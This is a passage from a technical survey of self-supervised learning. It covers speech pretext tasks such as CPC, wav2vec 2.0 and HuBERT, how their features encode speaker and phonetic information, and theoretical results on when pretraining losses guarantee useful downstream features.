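Here $x_{i+n}$ is the true frame, $y_i$ is the prediction made at frame $i$, and $T$ is the number of frames. Speech changes smoothly, so a network could predict the next frame fairly well by copying the current one. Predicting $n$ frames ahead makes copying less effective.

Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) predicts vectors instead of the sound itself. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, argue that a model wastes capacity if it has to reproduce every detail of a signal. An encoder turns each 10-millisecond frame of sound into a vector, and a second network summarises the vectors so far. For each of the next 12 frames, the model uses that summary to pick out the true vector from a set that also contains vectors of other frames, called negatives. The loss is InfoNCE, which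 this paper introduced and SimCLR later used for images.

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) hides parts of the recording and lets the network use the sound on both sides. About 49% of the frames are hidden, in stretches averaging 299 milliseconds. For each hidden frame, the network has to distinguish the true target from 100 distractors taken from other hidden frames of the same recording. The targets are discrete codes that the model learns during training. Each code combines one entry from each of two 320-entry tables, which allows up to 102,400 codes, and an extra loss term encourages the model to use all the entries equally often.

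HuBERT also hides stretches of sound, but its labels stay fixed during training. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) sort all the frames into clusters by similarity and use each frame's cluster number as its label. The network assigns a probability to every cluster, and the loss is cross-entropy, as in rotation prediction. For the first round of training, they cluster MFCCs, a compact standard description of a frame's spectrum. They then cluster the features from a middle layer of the trained network, which gives better labels, and train a new network from scratch on those labels.

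| Method | What the network receives | What it predicts | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| APC | Earlier frames | The spectrum of a later frame | None; the loss measures the error |
| CPC | Earlier frames | The vectors of later frames | Other frames, which the researchers choose |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Frames on both sides | A learned code for each hidden frame | 100 codes from the same recording |
| HuBERT | Frames on both sides | A cluster number for each hidden frame | All the other clusters |

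These tasks can greatly reduce the need for transcripts. After pretraining on 53,200 hours of audio, wav2vec 2.0 needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on LibriSpeech's easier test set. A separate language model trained on text helped it choose between possible transcripts, and without that model the error rate was 40.2%. Pretraining had taught the network a lot about speech sounds, but ten minutes of transcribed speech was too little to teach it English spelling.

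### When the voice is a useful cue

In CPC, the source of the negatives determines whether the network can solve the task by recognising the voice. Suppose a batch contains eight clips by eight different speakers, each with 128 frames, and the network must find the true frame among all 1,024. Guessing gives a loss of ln 1,024, or 6.931. A network that recognises only the voice can narrow the choice to the 128 frames of the right clip, which lowers the loss to ln 128, or 4.852. To lower it further, the network needs some information about what the person is saying.

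If the researchers remove the other 127 frames of the same clip from the candidates, the model can identify the right answer from the voice alone, and the loss can fall to zero without any knowledge of speech sounds. If they instead keep only the frames from that clip, the voice doesn't help the model choose.

Van den Oord and colleagues trained CPC with different sets of negatives and measured how accurately a linear probe named the phone in each frame, out of 41 possibilities:

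| Speakers among the negatives | Current recording included | Current recording excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 64.6% | 57.3% |
| Same speaker only | 65.5% | 64.6% |

Excluding the current recording lowered accuracy by 7.3 points when the negatives came from mixed speakers, but by only 0.9 points when they all came from the same speaker. The drop therefore comes mainly from the model being able to solve the task by recognizing the voice, not from losing the current recording as a source of negatives. Taking all negatives from the current recording gave 65.2%. Even the worst choice of negatives was far better than an untrained network, which scored 27.6%, so a model that could rely on the voice still learned some of the phonetic information. The same architecture trained on phone labels reached 74.6%.

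Chung and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in their version of CPC, which used nine negatives. When the model predicted two steps ahead, taking the negatives from the same recording instead of the whole batch lowered the phone error rate from 51.3% to 47.5%. When it predicted further ahead, the improvement was between 0.6 and 1.6 points.

CPC's features also carry information about who is speaking. When CPC was trained with mixed-speaker negatives, a linear probe on single-frame features identified the correct speaker among 251 with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 17.6% for MFCCs and 98.5% for a network trained on speaker labels.

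Drawing negatives from the same speaker does not remove speaker information from the features. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, tested two CPC models trained this way. A probe that had to choose between 40 speakers was wrong on only 0.45% of frames for the larger model and 10.21% for the smaller one. Liu and colleagues leave open why the models encode the speaker. A likely reason is that a vowel sounds different in a deep voice and a high one, so knowing the voice helps to predict the next frame's vector, even though the voice alone cannot distinguish candidates that share it. The loss also does not penalize features that encode the voice.

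APC uses no negatives, and its loss rewards any information that helps predict the spectrum. Its features were better than those of Chung and colleagues' CPC models for recognizing both phones and speakers. The lowest phone error rate was 33.5% for APC and 42.1% for CPC. For speakers, the researchers had a program decide whether two recordings came from the same person. The lowest equal error rate, the rate at which false matches and false rejections are equally common, was 3.43% for APC and 5.00% for CPC. These CPC models took spectra as input, whereas the original took the raw waveform, so the comparison may not hold for CPC in general.

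### Shortcuts other than the voice

wav2vec 2.0 takes all its distractors from the same recording as the target, but the network can still find shortcuts if the targets are too detailed. Baevski and colleagues replaced the discrete codes with the continuous vectors from which the model derives them. The network then picked the right target 78% of the time instead of 62%, but its word error rate after fine-tuning was 8.58% instead of 7.97%. They attribute this to details in the continuous vectors, such as the speaker and background sounds. A constant voice can't help the network tell apart two frames of the same recording, so the harmful details were probably ones that change over time, such as a passing noise.

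The network did best with a detailed input and a coarse target. When the researchers also gave it discrete codes as input, the word error rate rose to 12.18%.

The length of the hidden stretches also matters. Hiding single frames made the task trivial and produced features that were poor for speech recognition, as with small gaps in photographs. Hiding 10 frames at a time gave a lower word error rate than hiding 8, 12 or 15.

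CPC had a leak like the one in SimCLR. In *Unsupervised Pretraining Transfers Well Across Languages*, Rivière, Joulin and colleagues (2020) noticed that CPC's training was unstable and sometimes produced poor features. The encoder rescaled its values using averages over the whole batch, and these averages carried information from future frames to past ones. Rescaling each frame separately fixed the problem.

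They measured the effect with a test in which a program is given three short snippets and must pick which of two has the same sounds as the third. When the matching snippets came from different speakers, the fix reduced errors from 13.0% to 12.0%. Replacing CPC's linear predictor with a small transformer gave a much larger gain, reducing errors from 12.0% to 9.5%. Rivière and colleagues reasoned that if the predictor is too simple, the network below it has to do part of the prediction. A deeper decoder helped the masked autoencoder's linear probes for the same reason.

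HuBERT has a shortcut of its own if the loss includes the frames that the network receives. It can then learn to reproduce the clustering, which requires no knowledge of speech. Hsu and colleagues compared a loss on hidden frames only with a loss on visible frames only, using labels of different quality. They measured quality by how much of the uncertainty about the phone disappears once the label is known:

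| Source of the labels | Uncertainty removed | Word error rate, hidden frames | Word error rate, visible frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs, 100 clusters | 24% | 17.9% | 96.4% |
| First network, layer 6, 500 clusters | 64% | 11.9% | 23.3% |
| Second network, layer 9, 500 clusters | 70% | 10.8% | 13.8% |
| A system trained on transcripts | 81% | 10.4% | 9.8% |

A network trained to copy poor labels was almost useless, while one trained to predict the same labels from context was reasonable. With good labels, copying worked slightly better than predicting. Hsu and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness in the labels. If the clustering always gives similar sounds the same number, the sequence of numbers has patterns that come from the language, even when the clusters don't correspond to phones.

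### How far ahead to predict

The distance between the input and the target also affects which information is useful. Two frames 20 milliseconds apart usually belong to the same phone, since an average phone lasts about 80 milliseconds. Frames one second apart almost always belong to different words and mainly share the speaker, the microphone and the room. Increasing the distance should therefore shift what the model learns from phonetic content towards the speaker. But if the distance is too short, the frames have so much in common that matching them requires no knowledge of phones.

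Van den Oord and colleagues found strong evidence that the prediction distance can be too short. When CPC predicted only two steps ahead, phone accuracy was 28.5%, barely above the 27.6% of an untrained network. It rose to 57.6% with four steps, 63.6% with eight and 64.6% with 12, then fell slightly to 63.8% with 16. Two steps may be too few because the network can match vectors by the sound they share. The encoder's layer sizes imply that each vector covers about 29 milliseconds of sound, so vectors one or two steps apart are computed partly from the same stretch of the recording. Vectors three steps apart do not overlap.

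There is weaker evidence that predicting over a long distance favours information about the speaker. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Supported Factorized Variational Autoencoder for Unsupervised Learning*, Ebbers, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2020) say that a model probably learns this information, and they build a system on that assumption. They used a CPC loss with a distance of one second to train an encoder for the speaker's style. In one of their speaker-verification tests, features from a CPC network with this distance had an error rate of 6.7%, compared with 22.4% for i-vectors, an older standard method. They also trained a separate content encoder to make its features as hard as possible to match across one second, and report that these features contained little information about the speaker.

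However, the negatives in their system came from other recordings, so the voice would have been a useful cue at any distance. The experiment shows that the combination works but not how much the distance contributes.

Chung and colleagues varied the distance alone in APC. For a network with one layer, the results were:

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone error rate | 39.4% | 36.5% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 37.7% |
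| Speaker error rate | 4.71% | 4.07% | 4.14% | 4.14% | 5.14% | 5.29% |

The phone and speaker errors were both higher at 20 steps than at two to five. If longer distances favoured learning about the speaker, the speaker error should have kept falling. But 20 steps is only about a fifth of a second, so the experiment does not reach the distance that Ebbers and colleagues used. Predicting an exact spectrum so far ahead may also be too hard to teach the network much. A convincing test would compare short distances with one second, keep the negatives the same, and measure both phone and speaker errors.

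### Where the features hold the voice and the speech sounds

Chung and colleagues conclude that the lower layers of an APC network hold more information about the speaker and the upper layers more about phones. In a three-layer network that predicted one step ahead, the speaker error rate rose from 3.43% for the first layer to 3.79% for the second and 5.21% for the third.

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, compared 11 models that fill in hidden sound or learn to match speech with pictures. They measured how strongly each layer's features correlate with the identity of the phone or word. In wav2vec 2.0, both correlations peaked in the middle layers and dropped near the output, where the features became similar to the input again. In HuBERT, both stayed high in the upper layers. An untrained network's features hardly changed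 from layer to layer, so the pattern comes from training. A single well-chosen layer often did as well on later tasks as a weighted mixture of all the layers.

Within a layer, the voice and the speech sounds take up largely separate directions. Liu, Tang and Goldwater averaged the features of each speaker and of each phone (speech sound), then found the directions along which the speakers' averages differ most and did the same for the phones. On a scale from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones, the similarity between each of the 20 main speaker directions and its closest phone direction averaged only 0.13.

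This makes it possible to remove one without harming the other. If $v$ is a speaker direction of length 1, then

$$z' = z - (z^{\top}v)\,v$$

is the vector $z$ with its component along $v$ set to zero. Removing all 40 speaker directions from the larger CPC model raised the speaker probe's error from 0.45% to 82.30%, while the phone probe's error hardly changed, from 25.18% to 25.37%. In APC, the speaker error rose from 15.47% to 85.47% and the phone error from 36.29% to 36.75%. The method also worked, though less completely, with directions found from other speakers.

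Van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*, found an even simpler way to remove speaker information. The voice stays the same throughout a recording while the phones change, so averaging the features over the recording cancels most of the phonetic content and leaves the voice. When they subtracted this average from CPC features and rescaled the result, a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the speaker fell from 93.4% to 14.8%, and phone accuracy rose slightly, from 75.7% to 77.0%.

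But a probe with one hidden layer still identified the speaker 89.0% of the time after the same treatment, compared with 99.5% before it. Liu, Tang and Goldwater checked their own method only with linear probes, so it too may leave speaker information that linear probes can't detect.

Models other than CPC and APC also separate speaker and phonetic information. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the separation in six trained models, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. An untrained HuBERT also showed some separation in its last layers, so part of the effect may come from the architecture. In every trained model, layers with better separation tended to have higher phone accuracy. Accuracy correlated even more strongly with how evenly the phones' averages spread over the available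 directions, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across all the models and layers. These correlations do not establish whether the arrangement makes phones easier to identify or whether both improve for some other reason.

### More sound than meaning

The features that speech models learn mostly reflect how words sound, even though predicting speech well should sometimes require knowing what words mean. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", with pairs that have similar meanings, such as "dog" and "puppy". In every layer of every model tested, including versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the words that sound alike had more similar vectors. Words with similar meanings were still closer than random pairs.

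In most of these tests, the model received only the snippet containing the word, without any context that could have revealed its meaning. The order was the same when Choi and colleagues gave HuBERT the whole recording and cut the word out of its features afterwards. They acknowledge, however, that a trained classifier might find information about meaning that has little effect on the distance between two vectors.

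Choi and colleagues also question one argument that speech models capture meaning. The models do very well at classifying spoken commands by intent, such as switching on a light, and researchers had taken this as a sign that they capture meaning. Choi and colleagues trained a simple decision tree only on counts of the words in each command. It scored 100% on the standard version of one popular test, and it matched or beat the speech models on almost every version of the two tests they used. Recognising the words is enough to classify these commands, so a high score is not evidence that a model also captures meaning.

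### Is it the loss or the targets?

The layer patterns of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT may depend on both the form of the loss and the source of the targets. wav2vec 2.0 has to pick the right code from among distractors, while HuBERT has to predict a cluster label. Pasad and colleagues suspected that the source of the targets mattered more. The first HuBERT network, whose labels come from MFCCs, has its phonetic peak in a lower layer than later HuBERT networks do.

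In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) compared the two models' training objectives directly. They built a version of HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss, including its 100 distractors from the same recording, and kept everything else the same. They trained this version and the ordinary HuBERT on MFCC clusters, then trained new networks of both kinds on clusters from layer 6 of the ordinary first-round HuBERT.

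The round of training made a large difference and the loss made almost none. In the first round, both versions behaved like wav2vec 2.0. Their correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to its starting level by the last layer. In the second round, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less afterward. Information about the speaker was highest in the last layers in the first round but dropped there in the second. A third round of ordinary HuBERT training strengthened both patterns.

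Second-round networks benefit indirectly from the first round's training, so the cause could have been the total amount of training. To check, Huo and Dunbar trained wav2vec 2.0 for as many steps as both rounds combined, and it still resembled the first-round networks. The second round also used 500 clusters instead of 100, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, because Hsu and colleagues found that 500 MFCC clusters led to slightly worse speech recognition than 100.

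Clustering may explain why the features lose information about the speaker. When van Niekerk and colleagues replaced each CPC feature with the number of its cluster, out of 50, the accuracy of a speaker probe fell from 93.4% to 3.4%, close to the 2.5% expected from guessing. Phone accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 46.6%. Training a network to predict such numbers therefore does little to preserve speaker information in its last layers, and clusters of that network's features contain even less of it. Huo and Dunbar similarly propose that each round keeps the abstractions that were useful for predicting the previous labels and discards more of the rest.

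This is consistent with the finding that CPC's negatives matter. Changing the negatives in CPC changed whether the voice was a useful cue. Huo and Dunbar's two losses had the same cluster labels as targets, and neither gave the network much reason to use the voice, so the main difference between them was the formula. The formula by itself seems to matter less than what the network has to predict and what it has to distinguish the target from. Huo and Dunbar tested only the smaller size of these models and measured only correlations with phones, words and speakers, so the loss could still affect other features.

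Even small details of a target can matter. In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied S-JEPA, a speech model whose targets are probabilities over 100 clusters instead of a single cluster number. A frame might be 70% cluster A, 20% cluster B and 10% cluster C, which shows that it resembles B more than C. For comparison, they kept the top cluster and the probability values but randomly reassigned the smaller ones to other clusters, so the 20% might go to a cluster that sounds nothing like the frame.

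The researchers trained S-JEPA three times with each kind of target, using 20 hours of speech. The original targets led to higher phone accuracy each time, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points. These targets also made it easier to predict how the spectrum was changing, even after the researchers accounted for the current spectrum and the phone. In the one run they continued with ordinary targets, the gap in phone accuracy was still 1.77 points after 100,000 more steps.

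The gains in phone accuracy are small, and one is close to zero. It is also unclear whether the original assignments helped or the random ones did harm, because random assignments add noise that no network can predict from the sound. Training on targets that spread the remaining probability evenly over the other clusters would separate the two explanations, since those targets contain neither the similarities nor the noise.

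## When does solving a pretext task guarantee useful features?

Some pretext tasks have taught networks good features and others have allowed shortcuts, and researchers have mostly had to train a network to find out which. Since about 2020, theorists have proved conditions under which a good solution to a pretext task must contain what a downstream task needs. These guarantees depend on how the parts of an input are related, and they cover a network's predictions better than its internal features.

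### Predicting one half of an article from the other

Suppose every article in a collection is about either sport or cooking. A network reads the first half of an article, $X_1$, and predicts how often each word occurs in the second half, $X_2$. The downstream task is to name the topic, $Y$. Lee, Lei and colleagues proved in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (2021) that the best possible solution to such a task makes the topic readable by a linear probe. Their main assumption is conditional independence, meaning that once the topic is known, the first half gives no further information about the second.

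If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction for a first half $x_1$ is the average of $X_2$ over all articles that begin that way. That average splits up by topic:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid x_1] = \sum_y P(y \mid x_1)\,\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid x_1, y] = \sum_y P(y \mid x_1)\,\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid y]$$

The first step holds for any data, and the second uses the assumption to drop $x_1$ from the inner average. The prediction is then a sum of fixed lists of word frequencies, one for each topic, weighted by the topic probabilities, so it is a linear function of those probabilities.

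For example, take these invented frequencies for three words in the second half:

| Topic | "goal" | "oven" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cooking | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the first half makes sport 80% likely, the best prediction for "goal" is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. A linear probe can recover the probability of sport from this prediction, since 5 × 0.26 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the same formula works for every other article.

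Recovering the topic from the predicted frequencies requires a rank condition, which is that no topic's list of frequencies is a weighted sum of the other topics' lists. If the network had to predict only the frequency of "the", it would predict 0.6 for every article, and no probe could recover the topic. When the condition barely holds, small prediction errors cause large errors in the estimated probability. If "goal" had frequencies of 0.21 and 0.19, the formula would become 50 × frequency − 9.5, and a prediction error of 0.01 would shift the estimated probability by 0.5 instead of 0.05.

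The topic's probability may depend on the words of the first half in a very complicated way. The network learns this dependence without labels and needs labels only for the last, linear step. Lee and colleagues can therefore show that the number of labelled examples needed grows with the number of topics, not with the size of the network.

### Whatever both halves share

Suppose that half the writers are formal and half are casual. The two halves of a text are then no longer independent given the topic alone, because a casual opening predicts a casual ending. Lee and colleagues handle this by adding hidden variables to the label until independence holds again. Here the enlarged label combines topic and style and has four values, so the network must predict at least four numbers for the rank condition to hold.

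Suppose the program counts only four words, one characteristic of each combination. A combination's own word has a frequency of 0.4 in the second half and the other three have 0.2 each. For an article that is probably about sport and very probably casual, the best predictions are:

| Combination | Its word | Probability given the first half | Predicted frequency of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, sport | "victory" | 0.08 | 0.216 |
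| Casual, sport | "footie" | 0.72 | 0.344 |
| Formal, cooking | "cuisine" | 0.02 | 0.204 |
| Casual, cooking | "yummy" | 0.18 | 0.236 |

The probabilities of the two sport words add up to 0.56, and 5 × 0.56 − 2 gives 0.8, the probability that the topic is sport. Those of the two casual words add up to 0.58, so the same formula gives 0.9 for a casual style. A researcher who wanted only the topic gets the style as well, because style helps to predict the second half. Speech features include information about the speaker's voice for the same reason. A misprint in the first half that has no bearing on the second doesn't change the best prediction, so the ideal output contains no information about it.

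Real data never fit exactly. With $n$ labelled examples and $m$ combinations of label and hidden variables, Lee and colleagues bound the probe's error, up to constants and logarithms, by

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{m}{n} + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{CI}}^2 + \varepsilon_{\text{pre}}^2}{\beta^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, $\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}$ measures how much worse the network's predictions are than the best possible ones, and $\varepsilon_{\text{CI}}$ measures the dependence between the halves that the combinations don't explain. The number $\beta$ is small when the target barely differs between combinations, as with the frequencies of 0.21 and 0.19.

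For text, the hardest condition to meet is a small $\varepsilon_{\text{CI}}$. Lee and colleagues apply their result to articles that mix several topics, and find that the number of labels needed grows only with the number of topics, even though there are infinitely many possible mixtures. But they assume that each word is drawn independently given the mixture. In real text, "San" makes "Francisco" likely even when the topic and style are known, and these dependencies are strongest between neighbouring words.

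The derivation also applies in form to next-token prediction. If $X_2$ is a list with a 1 for the true next token and a 0 for every other token, its average is the list of next-token probabilities. Cross-entropy has the same ideal solution as squared error. Hidden variables for grammar and set phrases could restore independence, but the rank condition limits the number of combinations to the size of the vocabulary. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect a language model's predictions to reflect topic and style, but it doesn't provide a usable error figure for a real model.

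### A bound for next-word prediction

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, start from the downstream task instead. They observe that many classification tasks amount to completing a sentence. For example, one can check whether a film review is positive by comparing the probabilities of ":)" and ":(" as the next token. Adding "This movie is" to the review and comparing words such as "good" and "boring" works better.

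They call a task natural if a linear classifier can solve it from the true next-word probabilities. Precisely, a task is $(\tau, B)$-natural if some classifier whose weights all lie between $-B$ and $B$ has a loss of at most $\tau$. If a language model's cross-entropy is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value, then a linear classifier on the model's own next-word probabilities has a loss of at most

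$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how well the pretraining text covers the task. If film reviews are a typical 1% of it, $\gamma$ is 0.01.

The proof takes the classifier that works on the true probabilities and bounds how much its scores change when the model's probabilities replace them. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the squared change on each text to $2B^2$ times the model's excess cross-entropy on that text. In the worst case, all of the model's errors fall on film reviews, so the average excess over reviews is $1/\gamma$ times the average over all text. Taking the square root converts the bound on the squared change in score into a bound on the change in loss, so halving the error term requires cutting $\varepsilon$ to a quarter.

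The error term depends heavily on the prompt. In an invented example with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 1$, "good" and "boring" together have a probability of 0.01 after a review, so the classifier needs weights of about 100 to produce scores of about 1, and the error term is 20. If adding the words "This movie is" raises the probability to 0.5, weights of 2 are enough and the error term falls to 0.4. A bound of 20 guarantees nothing, because a classifier that always outputs zero has a loss of 1 under the hinge loss, a common penalty for classifiers. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the error term is 4 even with the added words. Saunshi and colleagues describe this treatment of $\gamma$ as pessimistic and give a refined version for models whose errors are spread more evenly.

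Many tasks aren't natural. For example, whether a review has an even number of letters has almost no effect on the next word, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe could find it.

The features people use are a language model's internal vector, which is much shorter than the list of tens of thousands of probabilities computed from it. Saunshi and colleagues proved the same bound for the average of the token vectors, each weighted by its probability under the model, provided that the classifier's weights are combinations of the token vectors' coordinates. They extend the bound to the internal vector only under an assumption that makes this average a linear function of the internal vector. In GPT-2, the best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the average's squared size unexplained.

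They also trained linear classifiers on each of these quantities from a small GPT-2, to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to sort news articles into four categories:

| Task | Internal vector | Average token vector | Probabilities of about 30 chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.5% | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| Film reviews with prompt | 89.4% | 87.3% | 85.4% |
| News | 90.7% | 84.6% | 83.8% |
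| News with prompt | 91.1% | 88.2% | 86.1% |

The probabilities of about 30 words were enough to achieve most of the performance on these tasks, which supports the idea that the tasks are natural. But the model's internal vector always performed best, and the theory doesn't explain why. The features apparently contain information, or arrange it, in a way that the model's next-word probabilities don't account for.

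### Equal loss with unequal features

A model's output depends on its final vector $h$ only through the dot products of $h$ with the token vectors. Suppose one coordinate of $h$ records whether the author is a doctor, and every token vector has a zero in that coordinate. Deleting the coordinate changes no prediction, so the loss stays the same, but a probe can no longer tell whether the author is a doctor. The next-token loss therefore can't determine the features, just as the contrastive loss could not.

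Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, demonstrated the effect on artificial languages simple enough for them to compute the lowest possible loss. Their models filled in hidden words, as BERT does, instead of predicting the next one. In one experiment, a random grammar generated the sentences, and linear probes had to identify hidden grammatical symbols that the sentences came from:

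| Model | Pretraining loss | Probe, task A | Probe, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that also tried to spoil the features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table in the last row has the lowest possible loss, because its "features" are the correct probabilities, yet it gave the worst results. Ordinary training therefore did more than fit the probabilities. Features also kept improving when training continued after the loss had levelled off, and larger models' features scored 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points higher than those of smaller models with almost the same loss.

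Liu and colleagues attribute this to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. On a third task with the same grammar, the ordinary model had a sharpness of 8.0 and a probe accuracy of 55.7%, while the spoiled model had a sharpness of 19.3 and a probe accuracy of 50.2%. They proved that stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, drifts towards flatter solutions among equally good ones. Even a perfect model can't be certain of a hidden word, so each new batch of text still changes the weights slightly, and these changes gradually move the model towards flatter solutions. The proof assumes that the best solutions form one smooth surface, and the experiments used a different training method, AdamW.

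A toy language shows why a flat solution might have better features. Each sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the model has to restore a hidden bracket. It can count brackets, or combine many random features that happen to give the right answers. Liu and colleagues proved that the flattest solution counts brackets, and that its features still work on strings whose brackets don't balance.

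These languages are much simpler than English, and the effect was strongest near the lowest possible loss, which Liu and colleagues could not reach on real text. Later work has extended the result in theory and found milder forms of it in practice. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can give nearly the same probabilities and still have dissimilar features. The proof covers a family of models that includes next-token predictors. They measured how close the probabilities were by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also the gap between a model's cross-entropy and its lowest possible value. They defined a stricter distance between models that, when small, does guarantee similar features. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer to one another by this distance.

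*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares language models of 0.5 to 1 billion weights that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training. Models with lower pretraining loss usually had better downstream results. But in three of the five groups, at least one model with a lower loss did worse downstream, and in three groups some models with similar losses had different results. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* found a much larger spread among small models that differed only in their random seed. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a weaker mismatch among eight models of 150 million weights. All seven models with lower loss than the baseline had higher average accuracy, but ranking the models by loss and by accuracy gave different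 orders. Test scores are noisy at that size, so the mismatch may be due to chance.

*LLMs on the Line* (2025), however, found that when two models trained on the same data have similar losses, they also have similar losses on many downstream tests. This held even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Pretraining data affected the relationship much more than architecture did. The researchers suggest that different architectures may learn very similar features from the same data.

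These findings are compatible because a loss on a downstream test depends only on a model's output. Two models can assign similar probabilities to most texts but differ in what a probe or further training can extract from their features. Equal loss on the same data is therefore decent evidence that two models will write similar text, but weaker evidence that they will respond similarly to fine-tuning.

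### Next-token prediction as a matching task

If the loss allows several sets of features, the pairs that training treats as matching may help predict which one a model learns. Balestriero and LeCun, whose 2026 paper rewrites the next-token loss as a joint-embedding objective, ask what a prefix and its continuation have in common. They share a subject, but also an author, a style and a choice of words, whereas two people's captions for the same photograph share little except the scene.

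Balestriero and LeCun analyse an idealised encoder that maps the two members of each positive pair to vectors that are as close together as possible, while keeping its $k$ coordinates uncorrelated and equal in variance. They show that this encoder retains the $k$ properties of the input that correlate most strongly between the two members of a pair.

They then divide each input into the state of the world that it describes and a nuisance, such as the wording. Let $\alpha_k$ be the correlation between partners for the $k$th most strongly shared property of the world, and $\beta_1$ the correlation for the most strongly shared property of the nuisance. If the partners are two altered copies of one text, the encoder spends at least one dimension on nuisance exactly when

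$$\beta_1 > \alpha_k$$

Suppose the three most strongly shared properties of the scene have correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 between partners, and the author's style has a correlation of 0.5. An encoder with two dimensions keeps the first two properties of the scene. An encoder with three also keeps the style, because 0.5 is greater than 0.3, and leaves out the third property of the scene. If the partners come from two authors who have only the scene in common, the style's correlation is zero and the three-dimensional encoder keeps all three properties of the scene.

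This extends the argument about topics and styles to cases where shared properties compete for an encoder's limited capacity. An encoder with enough capacity learns everything that both parts share, but a smaller one keeps only the most strongly shared properties, which is a form of feature suppression.

Balestriero and LeCun proved the condition for a single encoder that reaches the best possible solution, assuming that alterations affect the state of the world and the nuisance independently. They call its application to next-token prediction heuristic because the joint-embedding form of the next-token loss, though exact, uses a separate table of token vectors instead of a single encoder. The independence assumption is also doubtful for text, because subject and style are often related. Doctors, for example, write about medicine and in the style of doctors.

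A second part of Balestriero and LeCun's account is also heuristic. At the ideal solution, prefixes with the same next token cluster around that token's vector, so training implicitly treats them as matching. But sharing one next token is weak evidence that two prefixes have similar meanings, since "the" follows prefixes about everything and two descriptions of a dog on a beach may continue differently. A model would need long chains of shared continuations, and so a great deal of text, to learn that two texts describe the same scene. Balestriero and LeCun offer this as the reason language models come to resemble vision models mainly through scale.

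### Agreement with vision models

To test the account, Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders on descriptions of web images. Each image had its original web description (alt-text) and two captions written by an image-captioning model. One encoder learned to match different descriptions of the same image. Others, with the same architecture and training text, learned to predict the next token or to match two masked copies of one description.

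The researchers compared each text model with DINOv2, a separately trained image encoder, on 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours among DINOv2's vectors and the caption's ten nearest neighbours among the text model's vectors. The score is the fraction of neighbours the two lists share, which would be about 0.01 by chance.

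| Text model | Training | Agreement with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 109 million weights | Matching texts of the same image | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Next token | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | Next token | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text encoder | Matching captions to images | 0.124 |
| Encoder, 109 million weights | Next token | 0.111 |
| Encoder, 109 million weights | Matching masked copies of one text | 0.088 |

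The small matching encoder beat a language model that had 660 times as many weights and had trained on more than 100 times as many tokens. It also learned faster than the next-token model of its own size. It reached a score of 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while the next-token model reached 0.111 after 900 million, 42 times as many.

The factor of 42 is inexact. Each sample for the matching encoder contained three texts, so the difference in tokens was a factor of 14. Balestriero and LeCun also scored the next-token model only at the end of its run, so it may have reached 0.109 earlier. They used different learning rates and batch sizes for the two models, and tuned the settings only for the matching encoder. Still, a 33-million-weight version of the matching encoder led by 0.108 to 0.071 when both objectives had the same number of samples.

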